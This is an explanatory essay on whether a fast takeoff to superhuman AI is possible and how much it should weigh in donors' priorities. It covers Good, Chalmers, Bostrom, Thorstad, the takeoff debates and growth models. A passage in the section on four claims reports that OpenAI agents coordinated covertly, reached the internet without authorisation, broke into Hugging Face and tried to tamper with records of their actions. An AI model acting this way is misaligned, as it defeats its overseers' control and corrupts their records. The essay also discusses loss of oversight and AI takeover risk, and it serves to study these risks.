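# Fast takeoff of superhuman AI: judging whether it is possible and how much it should count in altruistic priorities

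## What a fast takeoff is and why some donors plan for it

In writing about artificial intelligence, a takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, too short for governments, courts and companies to respond at their usual pace. It ends with superhuman AI, which exceeds the best humans across most intellectual work, not just in one field such as chess. People who expect a fast takeoff usually think it would happen through AI helping to design better AI. AI systems already do this, and researchers call it recursive self-improvement even when the contribution is small. If the contribution grows large enough, each generation of AI could shorten the wait for the next.

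People who have studied the question for years disagree about whether a fast takeoff can happen. Some donors nonetheless put work on AI risk ahead of causes such as malaria prevention, where trials have measured what a donation achieves. Their argument has several steps, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

### I. J. Good's argument

The argument is much older than the AI systems it now concerns. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made it in a few lines. With the steps numbered, and with one that Good left unstated written in, it runs:

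1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far outdoes every human, however clever, in every kind of intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is a kind of intellectual work.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can and so, since people designed it, a machine better than itself.
4. Each new machine improves on the last by enough, and arrives soon enough, for the gains to build up instead of petering out.
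5. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Step 4 is an addition to Good's argument, which went straight from step 3 to step 5 with the word "unquestionably". The claim about speed depends entirely on step 4, because steps 1 to 3 can hold whether progress speeds up or slows down. Suppose the first successor takes a year to design and every later one brings an equally large improvement. If each takes half as long as the one before, the entire series takes less than two years, however many machines it contains. If each takes twice as long, because the easy improvements have already been made, the fifth successor arrives after 31 years.

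Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who defends Good's conclusion, examined this gap at book length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Yudkowsky identified the growth rate of "cognitive reinvestment" as the quantity to find, and called it an open problem. Economists of innovation have an equation for it, in which the answer depends on whether research gets harder faster than the supply of researchers grows. The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered an early reason to expect a fast pace. Getting from present technology to human-level AI looks much harder than getting from there to superintelligence, so the last stretch may go quickly even if the first is long. This judgement about relative difficulty needs its own evidence.

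Good's paragraph is best known for calling the ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". The technology site Gizmodo ends its quotation there. The transcript of a talk called *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* includes the rest of Good's sentence, which adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good saw the problem of control, yet his paper's abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

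### What counts as fast

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the future of AI on a blog. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many inventors building on one another's work over decades or centuries. Writers on both sides have since proposed definitions of "fast" and "slow" that measure different things.

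In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long it takes to get from roughly human-level machine intelligence to "strong superintelligence", which means vastly more intellectual capacity than present-day humanity has in total. According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Duration matters because it affects which responses are feasible, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter.

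*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects to what Bostrom calls a "fast" takeoff on the grounds that scientific and engineering projects do not work over hours or days. This objection is strong against a takeoff over a weekend but much weaker against one that takes nine months, and most current writers on the subject have months in mind.

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, proposed in 2018 to define takeoff speed by the growth of the world economy instead. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. At 3% annual growth, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be an upheaval.

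AI Impacts, a research group, looked for precedents in which the world economy doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and the other between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of agriculture. The earlier case is less certain because records are so sparse. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify. Output estimates for prehistory are rough, so the findings are better evidence that such jumps are rare than that they happened on these dates.

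The most recent of the main definitions mentions neither superintelligence nor GDP. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI advances into months or less. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They focus on a software-driven intelligence explosion, which comes from better algorithms, data and code while computing hardware stays roughly fixed, because a company can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost at once, whereas new chips require years of manufacturing and construction. They admit that defining the term precisely is tricky and leave that to future work.

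A hypothetical scenario shows how much the definitions differ. In January, an AI company has a system that matches human experts in most intellectual work. By the end of September, its successors far exceed humanity's combined ability, and the field has made as much progress in those nine months as it previously would have made in six years. Building factories and power stations and getting permits take longer. World output grows by 10% in the first year and by 20%, 25% and 30% in the next three, so it slightly more than doubles over four years. It first doubles within a single year in year seven.

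| Definition | Yardstick | Reading in the example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months or less | Time from human level to far beyond it | Nine months | Fast |
| Bostrom | Time from human level to strong superintelligence | Nine months | Moderate |
| Christiano | Whether a four-year doubling of world output comes before a one-year doubling | Four-year doubling by year four, one-year doubling in year seven | Slow |
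| Chan and colleagues | Compression of AI progress | Six years' progress in nine months | Intelligence explosion |

The opposite mismatch is also possible. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it doesn't. If AI accounts for 1 unit of output in 100 and quadruples every year while everything else stands still, total output goes from 100 to 103, 115, 163 and 355. It more than doubles in the fourth year, after growing by less than two thirds over the previous four years. By Christiano's test, this is a fast takeoff, even though AI grew at the same rate throughout.

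Using "slow" to mean "smooth" adds to the confusion. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* traces this usage to Christiano, who expected takeoff to be both smooth and late, and argues that a smooth takeoff may well be faster in calendar time. The forecaster Tom Davidson's model predicts a takeoff that is both smooth and quick. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, it puts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI following within another year.

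The most useful yardstick for deciding how worried to be may be a question that Ajeya Cotra poses in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. If AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who improve batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft, how many years of progress, at the old human pace, would those fields make in each calendar year? People with the fast view expect software to improve rapidly for months while little changes in the physical world, followed by centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop of AI improving AI is not complete until machines also do the physical work, such as making chips, so the transformation takes some years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect AI only to speed research up modestly or to keep it from slowing down. She thinks much of the disagreement over AI policy stems from how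 people answer her question.

### Four claims to keep apart

The case for spending money on AI risk because of a fast takeoff relies on four claims:

1. Superhuman AI is possible.
2. It arrives quickly once AI reaches roughly human level.
3. It is dangerous.
4. Money spent now changes the outcome.

Events in 2026 have given the most support to the claim that a fast takeoff is possible. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, made up of Lean's users and developers, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Hardly anyone had expected a proof so soon.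 Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Experienced forecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem (one of a short list of famous prize problems) would be solved by the end of the year.

In mathematics, at least, AI now does work beyond what the best humans were managing. In May an OpenAI model resolved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, in September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. A single proof would be weaker evidence because it might be a fluke of the problem, and mathematicians are still working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

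Williams raises the possibility that the intelligence behind the Riemann proof does not extend far beyond abstract domains like mathematics and coding, so the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. Chan and colleagues also allow that AI could be superhuman in mathematics or cybersecurity long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time. One reason to expect this unevenness is that a model can learn immediately whether its attempts at mathematics and coding succeeded, while feedback in biology is often slow, noisy or expensive. AI research is closer to mathematics in this respect, because an AI agent can test a change to a program and observe the result. The proofs are therefore slightly better evidence of how AI will do at AI research than of how it will do at biology. They don't settle how fast a takeoff would be, because they show only a level of ability,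 and a takeoff depends on how fast that ability turns into better AI.

AI can also be dangerous without a fast takeoff, though Chan and colleagues see three ways in which an intelligence explosion would add to the danger. Capabilities could advance faster than the defences against them: AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one recipient at a time. Humans could lose oversight of the research as they take less part in it. And a modest lead for one state or company could become a decisive one, which would weaken every existing check on power. Oversight has already failed in one case when no takeoff was under way. OpenAI set roughly 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another, but they coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet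 without authorisation, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that, on balance, a slow takeoff is more likely to end well, though it is not unambiguously safer. Faster progress would also bring medical cures sooner, and AI could speed up safety research along with everything else.

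The claim about money gets the least attention and matters most to a donor. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, addresses the related question of when to spend. It separates how probable a scenario is from leverage, which is how much difference a given strategy makes if that scenario happens. The same distinction applies to fast takeoff. An unlikely takeoff could still deserve money if a little preparation would help a lot, while a likely one could leave donors with nothing useful to buy.

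Someone who gives each of the four claims an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all four together only a 41% chance. That kind of estimate suits work that would help only in a fast takeoff, but it is too low for AI safety work in general, because some of that work would also help in a slow one.

### What a donor has to weigh

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a tyranny that never ends. A disaster that killed millions but left the survivors able to recover would not qualify. Chan and colleagues describe the extinction or marginalisation of humanity as the most extreme outcome that losing control over AI could have. For donors who count future generations, the loss in such a case includes everyone who would otherwise have lived, which is the source of the very large numbers in the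 debate.

Donors use expected value to compare a small chance of preventing an enormous harm with a certain but limited good. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results.

- Programme A will certainly save 100 lives: 1 × 100 = 100 lives.
- Programme B has a 1% chance of saving 20,000 lives and otherwise saves nobody: 0.01 × 20,000 = 200 lives.

B has the higher expected value, even though it fails 99 times in 100. But if its true chance of success is 0.1%, its expected value falls to 20 lives, a fifth of A's. A donor who saw it fail once could not tell whether its chance of success had been 1% or 0.1%, because failure is very likely either way.

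Comparing whole problem areas in this way is called cause prioritisation. Donors in the effective altruism movement, which looks for where a given sum does the most good, commonly break the comparison into three factors. Importance is the good done by solving a given share of the problem. Tractability is the share of the problem solved when its resources rise by a given percentage. Neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra dollar raises those resources. Multiplying the three gives the good that an extra dollar does. An extra million dollars raises spending by 10% in a field that has 10 million, but by 0.01% in a field that has 10 billion, so a smaller problem that few people fund can be the better use of the money.

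For malaria prevention, a donor can fill in most of this from evidence. Researchers have run trials comparing deaths in villages with and without bed nets, and worked out a cost per life saved. The importance of a fast takeoff may be many orders of magnitude greater, but it depends on a probability that informed people dispute, and estimates of tractability are close to guesswork because nobody has steered a takeoff before. Waiting for better evidence is also risky. Chan and colleagues point out that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to set up, and would come too late if work began only after the capabilities had arrived. A donor who finds that persuasive has to pay for preparations before knowing whether a fast takeoff will happen, with money that would otherwise have bought nets.

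## Check whether anything known rules it out

No known law of physics or theorem forbids a fast takeoff, though people have tried to prove it impossible. A proof would have to show either that no machine can far exceed human intelligence, or that no process can get there from human level within months. We could then dismiss a fast takeoff as easily as an engineer can reject a perpetual-motion machine without testing it, because it would violate the conservation of energy.

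An ordinary computer, left to its own data, cannot produce a machine that solves problems no ordinary computer can solve. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord concluded from this that AI could never reach superintelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers replies in *The Singularity: A Reply* that superintelligence doesn't require such a machine. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same class of computing power, so a machine could be far more intelligent than Einstein without leaving that class. The AI researcher Drew McDermott pointed out that a series of ever smaller improvements can converge on a limit, but this doesn't show that AI would improve in that way. Physics limits speed and energy, but Chalmers sees little reason to think the human brain is near those limits. It would be surprising if evolution had stopped just short of the maximum.

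There is also no proof that AI far beyond human level is possible. Chalmers admits he has no knockdown argument for it. An example would settle the question, but no AI system has yet gone from human level to far beyond it across most intellectual work. Thorstad (2024), one of the idea's most thorough critics, says in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that his objections do not make it physically impossible.

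### The case for possibility

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt Good's argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to name the step that fails:

1. Within centuries, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Within decades after that, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Within further decades, there will be AI as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

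Each step assumes that the builders don't stop because of something like a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to go on. For step 1, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should manage it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weakness in the evolution argument. Even if intelligence almost never evolves, anyone who asks how easily it evolves must live on a planet where it did, so our history is poor evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. Chalmers now relies mainly on the brain argument. Step 2 is plausible because programmers can usually improve a program or a learning method once it works.

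Step 3 depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, then after 49 generations the newest is more than 100 times as intelligent as the original. If the gains instead shrink from 10% to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence keeps rising but levels off about 21% above where it began. As evidence for the thesis, Chalmers cites Alan Turing, whose relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance.

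A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a parody of Good's argument. A superteacher is someone trained to teach better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so superteachers would train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people would expect one, because a teacher who is 10% better may not train pupils who teach 10% better. Good's argument has the same form, so the form alone can't justify its conclusion. Defenders have to show that gains carry over from one generation to the next in AI design in a way they don't in teaching.

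Someone could also grant all three of Chalmers's steps and still reject a takeoff lasting months, since the steps allow it to take decades. Chalmers gets a faster pace by separately assuming that such AI would run on hardware much faster than a brain.

Bostrom addressed pace directly with a formula:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one unit of intelligence. After a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system contributes most of the effort to improve itself, so effort grows with its intelligence. How fast intelligence grows then depends on how recalcitrance changes. In the table, intelligence starts at 1 and initially rises by 1/18 of a unit per month, and effort stays proportional to intelligence.

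| Recalcitrance as intelligence (I) rises | Growth | After 18 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with I² | Slowing | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Rises with I | Steady | 2 | 3 |
| Stays constant | Exponential | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| Falls as 1/I | Hyperbolic | No finite value | – |

Bostrom's example uses the assumption in the last row, with human developers continuing to contribute. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. No real quantity does that, so the formula must break down earlier. It could break down at twice human level or at a million times human level, and we can't tell which from the formula.

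Bostrom expected recalcitrance to stay flat or fall around human level, because a project could buy more hardware, the AI could quickly read what people have written, and a single missing insight might be the last piece to arrive. *Superintelligence 6* includes a good reply to the first two points, which is that developers would already have used both on the way to human level. It also illustrates how far an ordinary company is from the crossover. If Google makes search 10% faster and its staff spend 0.5% of their hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. The feedback becomes strong only when the product does a large part of its makers' work.

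The best evidence that intelligence doesn't need enormous resources is the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, while a gaming graphics card draws several hundred. The brain proves that human-level intelligence is possible with that much power, but not that greater intelligence is. Obvious things to try include more neurons, faster ones, or many copies that pool what they learn.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, draws a more radical conclusion from this evidence. Byrnes argues that general intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered, because the brain's design has to fit into a small genome and the cortex consists of roughly 100 million repeats of much the same unit. Byrnes thinks language models lack this core and make up for it with vast amounts of computing and labour. Once someone finds it, training a human-level AI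 might need about one gaming graphics card. Going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of work and at most about two calendar years, even without recursive self-improvement.

One objection is that if so powerful a design existed, someone would have found it by now. Byrnes answers that simple ideas, such as putting wheels on suitcases, can stay hidden for a long time, and that a million-dollar prize had not produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The second example is now out of date. Claude, a language model, has since helped Levent Alpöge prove the hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities have certified the proof. This also counts against Byrnes's prediction that language models would remain research aids comparable to other software. If a simpler design exists, AI may well be what finds it.

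A stronger objection is that a crude version would probably come first. A company with large data centres could run a design that needs 1,000 times as much computing as the final one, which would give the world warning of the new approach. Byrnes replies that a gradual takeoff requires some problem that is slow to fix, and he can't see what it would be. Inefficiency could be that problem. Byrnes's scenario is possible, but much of its support comes from his opinions about how the brain works, and neuroscientists still disagree about that.

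### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants that AI may reach roughly human level, but he disputes the claim that its intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude. To show how such projections fail, he cites a 1960 model that predicted world population would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations now expects the population to level off around 2100.

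He begins by saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. By "extraordinary" he means improbable before seeing the evidence, so he is stating his starting view without giving a reason for it. His other objections add more to his case.

**Ideas get harder to find.** Thorstad argues that researchers make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from who works on it.

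He is probably right about that, but research effort can grow too. Chips kept improving throughout the period because the industry kept adding people and money. AI that does research would add researchers much faster than universities can train them. Whether effort would grow faster than difficulty has to be settled by measurement, and this objection includes no measurements for AI research.

**Bottlenecks.** If one tenth of a process can't go any faster, the whole process can speed up at most tenfold, however fast the rest goes. Thorstad adds that new hardware needs mines, factories and power, which nobody can make thousands of times faster overnight. This is a serious objection to growth through many orders of magnitude, but a much weaker one to a fast takeoff, because a tenfold speed-up would still fit five years of progress into six months. If half of the process can't go any faster,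 the maximum speed-up is twofold and the same progress takes two and a half years. The strength of the objection therefore depends on the size of the slow part, which has to be measured in actual AI research.

**Resource limits.** The smallest transistors are about ten atoms wide, chips overheat if they draw too much power, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Growth in hardware must therefore end at some point, but not necessarily near human level, and better software can get more out of existing chips. Chalmers acknowledges that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources, but expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI.

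**Hardware grows faster than intelligence.** The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Thorstad doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent over that time. He cites research in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding.

But whether progress is linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are designed so that a 400-point advantage means odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating rises linearly while its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold each time. Chalmers concedes that his own argument has the same weakness, since an explosion on one measure of intelligence can be a modest rise on another. Neither curve directly shows what the system can do at each level, which is what matters.

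Thorstad then responds to the arguments on the other side. He says Turing is only one case, from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. He also objects that Chalmers moves from design ability to intelligence, although many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and much worse at designing computers. Chalmers had anticipated part of this. His argument can replace intelligence with any ability that helps to create systems with more of the same ability, such as programming, and it needs to hold for only a limited number of generations. Thorstad answers that it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. Today's AI systems can write programs, so researchers can now test the thesis on them. Until they do, Turing's example isn't enough to support a claim about dozens of generations.

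Thorstad argues that most of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance are either ordinary improvements, such as more data, or restatements of the hope that one insight will be enough. The remaining reason is historical. Bostrom supposed that computers had doubled in capability every 18 months on roughly constant effort. Because each doubling is a bigger step than the last, constant effort would mean that recalcitrance was falling. Thorstad replies that effort rose 18-fold and that intelligence did not keep pace with hardware.

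The correction for effort matters little. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the transistor count by about three million, so even with an 18-fold rise in effort, the effort behind each added transistor fell more than 100,000-fold. Bostrom's conclusion survives if intelligence rose in proportion to the transistor count, but fails if each doubling counts as one equal step in intelligence, because recalcitrance then rose 18-fold. Bostrom gave no good reason to prefer the first scale. Thorstad's evidence for the second comes largely from measures like chess ratings, which have the problem described above.

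### A leap, or a slightly worse version first

The best-known disputes about takeoff are largely about precedent. In the collected Hanson and Yudkowsky debate, Hanson asked why Good's reasoning doesn't apply to other tools that help make better tools, such as the rapidly self-improving set of computer tools that Douglas Engelbart proposed. He also doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought that AI could go from human-like to unimaginably superintelligent in anywhere from a few hours to a few years.

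Christiano later took over the gradualist side. His principle, as Astral Codex Ten presents it, is that anyone who can build something impressive could probably have built a slightly worse but still useful version a little earlier. Ships, computers and chess programs improved this way. Yudkowsky's counterexamples are the atomic bomb, which had no slightly worse predecessor that destroyed half a city, and the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which was the first that could fly.

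They argued longest over chimpanzees and humans. Brains grew for hundreds of millions of years with modest results, and then a fairly small change led to science and nuclear weapons. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for technology, so simple improvements went unused, whereas AI companies are looking for such improvements and would make them as they went along. Yudkowsky answered that humans had not evolved to build nuclear plants either. Their brains became general enough to make tools and outwit one another, and this also enabled them to do physics.

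Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at self-improvement to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky objected that a small change in a feedback loop can have enormous effects. For example, if a nuclear chain reaction starts with a million neutrons and each leads on average to 0.999 new ones, about 45 remain after 10,000 generations, but if each leads to 1.001, there are about 22 billion. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI research probably has no threshold like this, because discoveries don't decay and AI can take over the research gradually, just as an intern can do much of a laboratory's work before being able to run it.

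That makes a sudden leap by one project less likely, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's best point, which is that "before" could mean five years or five days before. If slightly worse versions come a few weeks apart, Christiano can be right about the order of events and the takeoff can still be fast. Precedents don't settle how long the interval would be, since both men cite real ones and the answer depends on which ones a reader prefers. Even Christiano, the leading gradualist, put the chance of a fast takeoff, in his sense, at about one third, so he did not think history rules it out.

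### Capability and its effects

Another sceptical argument is about what happens after a capable system exists. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world, rather than to a new species. In slides on the same thesis, Narayanan separates invention (new methods and capabilities, such as a language model), innovation (products built from them, such as an AI code editor) and diffusion (people adopting the products and adapting to them). Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades, because firms have to reorganise their work and regulators have to approve the riskier uses.

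They also argue that a more capable system doesn't automatically have more power, since institutions decide what it may do. They reject a fast takeoff in the next few years, but not necessarily superintelligence in the long run, according to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an account of Kapoor's debate with the forecaster Eli Lifland in May 2025.

Their follow-up of September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describes the thesis as a worldview opposed to the superintelligence one, and acknowledges that each can seem self-evident to people who hold it. Interest in the original essay had surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange and told new converts that they might have misunderstood the essay, since one product release shouldn't change anyone's view of where AI is heading. By that standard, one spectacular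 proof doesn't refute the thesis either. The question was still open in May 2026, when Thompson (2026) asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI is normal.

Slow adoption is a good reason to expect GDP to lag behind AI's abilities. It is a weaker reason to expect those abilities to grow slowly, because a company can use its AI for its own research without waiting for customers. Slow adoption also gives little protection against harm. Yudkowsky agrees that regulation holds back useful products such as self-driving cars, and concludes that AI could destroy the world before most people can buy a self-driving car. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without needing the company to adopt them first. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore works best against predictions of a sudden economic boom.

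### Two errors about possibility

People on both sides overstate what these arguments show. Some assume that a fast takeoff is likely because nobody has shown it to be impossible. No law of nature prevents a fair coin from landing heads twenty times in a row, yet the chance is about one in a million. Thorstad is right that Bostrom sometimes makes this mistake, for instance when he offers the mere possibility of one decisive insight as a reason to expect a fast takeoff.

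Others treat "unproven" as "impossible". Thorstad comes close to this when he writes that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", though most of his paper shows only that particular arguments for it are weak. Learning that an argument is flawed should lower someone's confidence in its conclusion, but often not by much. Suppose a reader gives a fast takeoff a 10% chance and then learns that all the published arguments for it have serious gaps. If the arguments would be that poor 90% of the time when no fast takeoff is coming, and 60% of the time when one is, the reader's estimate should fall to about 7%.

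## Calculate whether self-improvement would speed up or fade

AI that did its own research would keep speeding up only if its research capacity grew faster than the research got harder. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a simplified example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In it, one AI system writes one research paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to halve the computing power the AI needs, so the same computers can then run two copies. The next halving takes more papers because the easiest ideas are gone.

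Suppose the second halving takes six papers, which two copies write in three months. If the third takes 18 papers, four copies need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. Suppose instead that the second halving takes only three papers and the third takes 4.5. The first three halvings then take 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1 month, and if the pattern continued forever, the infinite series would finish within eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up in the second because the work needed for each halving rises by less than a factor of two, while the workforce doubles each time.

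### The standard model

Economists put the same idea into an equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software quality. One way to measure it is by the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. If this year's AI systems need a third as much as last year's, A has tripled. E is research labour, and dA/dt is how fast A rises.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect it to be lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some steps have to wait for others. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by only 62%.

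The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder research becomes as software improves. If β is 0, a fixed team improves software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team's percentage gain halves each time A doubles. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI developers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

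The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two co-authors tested its central assumption in fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, and found that steady progress had required more and more research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an estimate that research effort grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015, a 36-fold increase overall. In the model, Thorstad's objection that ideas get harder to find means that β is above zero.

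Self-improvement could still speed up even if β is positive. The 18-fold rise in research effort behind Moore's law was spread over about 21 doublings of the transistor count, so each doubling needed only about 14% more effort than the one before. If the research workforce had doubled whenever the transistor count did, progress in chips would have accelerated enormously. The workforce grew much more slowly than that because chips can't do research.

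AI might. Under full automation, AI systems do all the research, so the amount of research labour depends on the quality of the software. If AI becomes twice as cheap to run, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Chan and colleagues therefore set E = kA, where k is a constant, and substitute it into the equation:

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

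(dA/dt) ÷ A = c × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, this rate rises as software improves, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress fades. The usual measure is the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When r is 1, growth continues at a constant rate. For chips, r was about 5 on the figures above, although those count spending on equipment as well as labour. With computing hardware fixed, only labour would grow, so r for software should be lower than a figure that counts both.

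Setting E = kA is exactly right when better software only makes AI cheaper to run. When it makes AI more capable instead, the right equation depends on how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective workforce still grows in proportion, but admit that this is questionable. A huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If so, gains in capability matter more than the model assumes.

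### Seventeen months or nine years

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. The difference between the exponents is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling then takes 1/1.31, or 76%, as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements currently take to double the efficiency of AI training. Nine doublings take

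4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

Software quality is then 512 times its starting level, and progress is more than ten times as fast, so what takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Now take λ = 0.7 and β = 1.0, so that r is 0.7. Each doubling takes 2^0.3, or 1.23, times as long as the last, and nine of them take

4.5 × (1.23^9 − 1) ÷ (1.23 − 1) ≈ 107 months.

That is almost nine years, for the same total improvement from the same starting speed.

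| Months taken by | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3rd doubling | 2.6 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| 5th doubling | 1.5 | 4.5 | 10.3 |
| 9th doubling | 0.5 | 4.5 | 23.8 |
| All nine | 17 | 40.5 | 107 |

The 17-month result depends heavily on the assumption about labour. With these exponents, progress accelerates only if each doubling of software quality raises the effective workforce by more than about 65%. If it raises the workforce by 50%, progress fades.

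The starting speed also matters a great deal, and full automation would probably change it. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. AI systems use roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's systems. Eth and Davidson point out that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, though the amount needed would then fall.

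In their main illustration, Eth and Davidson suppose that the first doubling after full automation takes one month. On that assumption, the nine doublings in the table would take less than four months if r is 1.39, and about two years if r is 0.7. Their own calculation for r = 0.7 uses a λ of 1, so progress fades a little faster, and each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. The first five doublings still take no more than 300 days and make software about 30 times better. An r below 1 therefore rules out runaway acceleration, but progress could still be very fast for months. We can't tell from the model whether a 30-fold improvement would be enough to take AI from human level to far beyond it, because A measures efficiency and nobody knows how much efficiency that would take.

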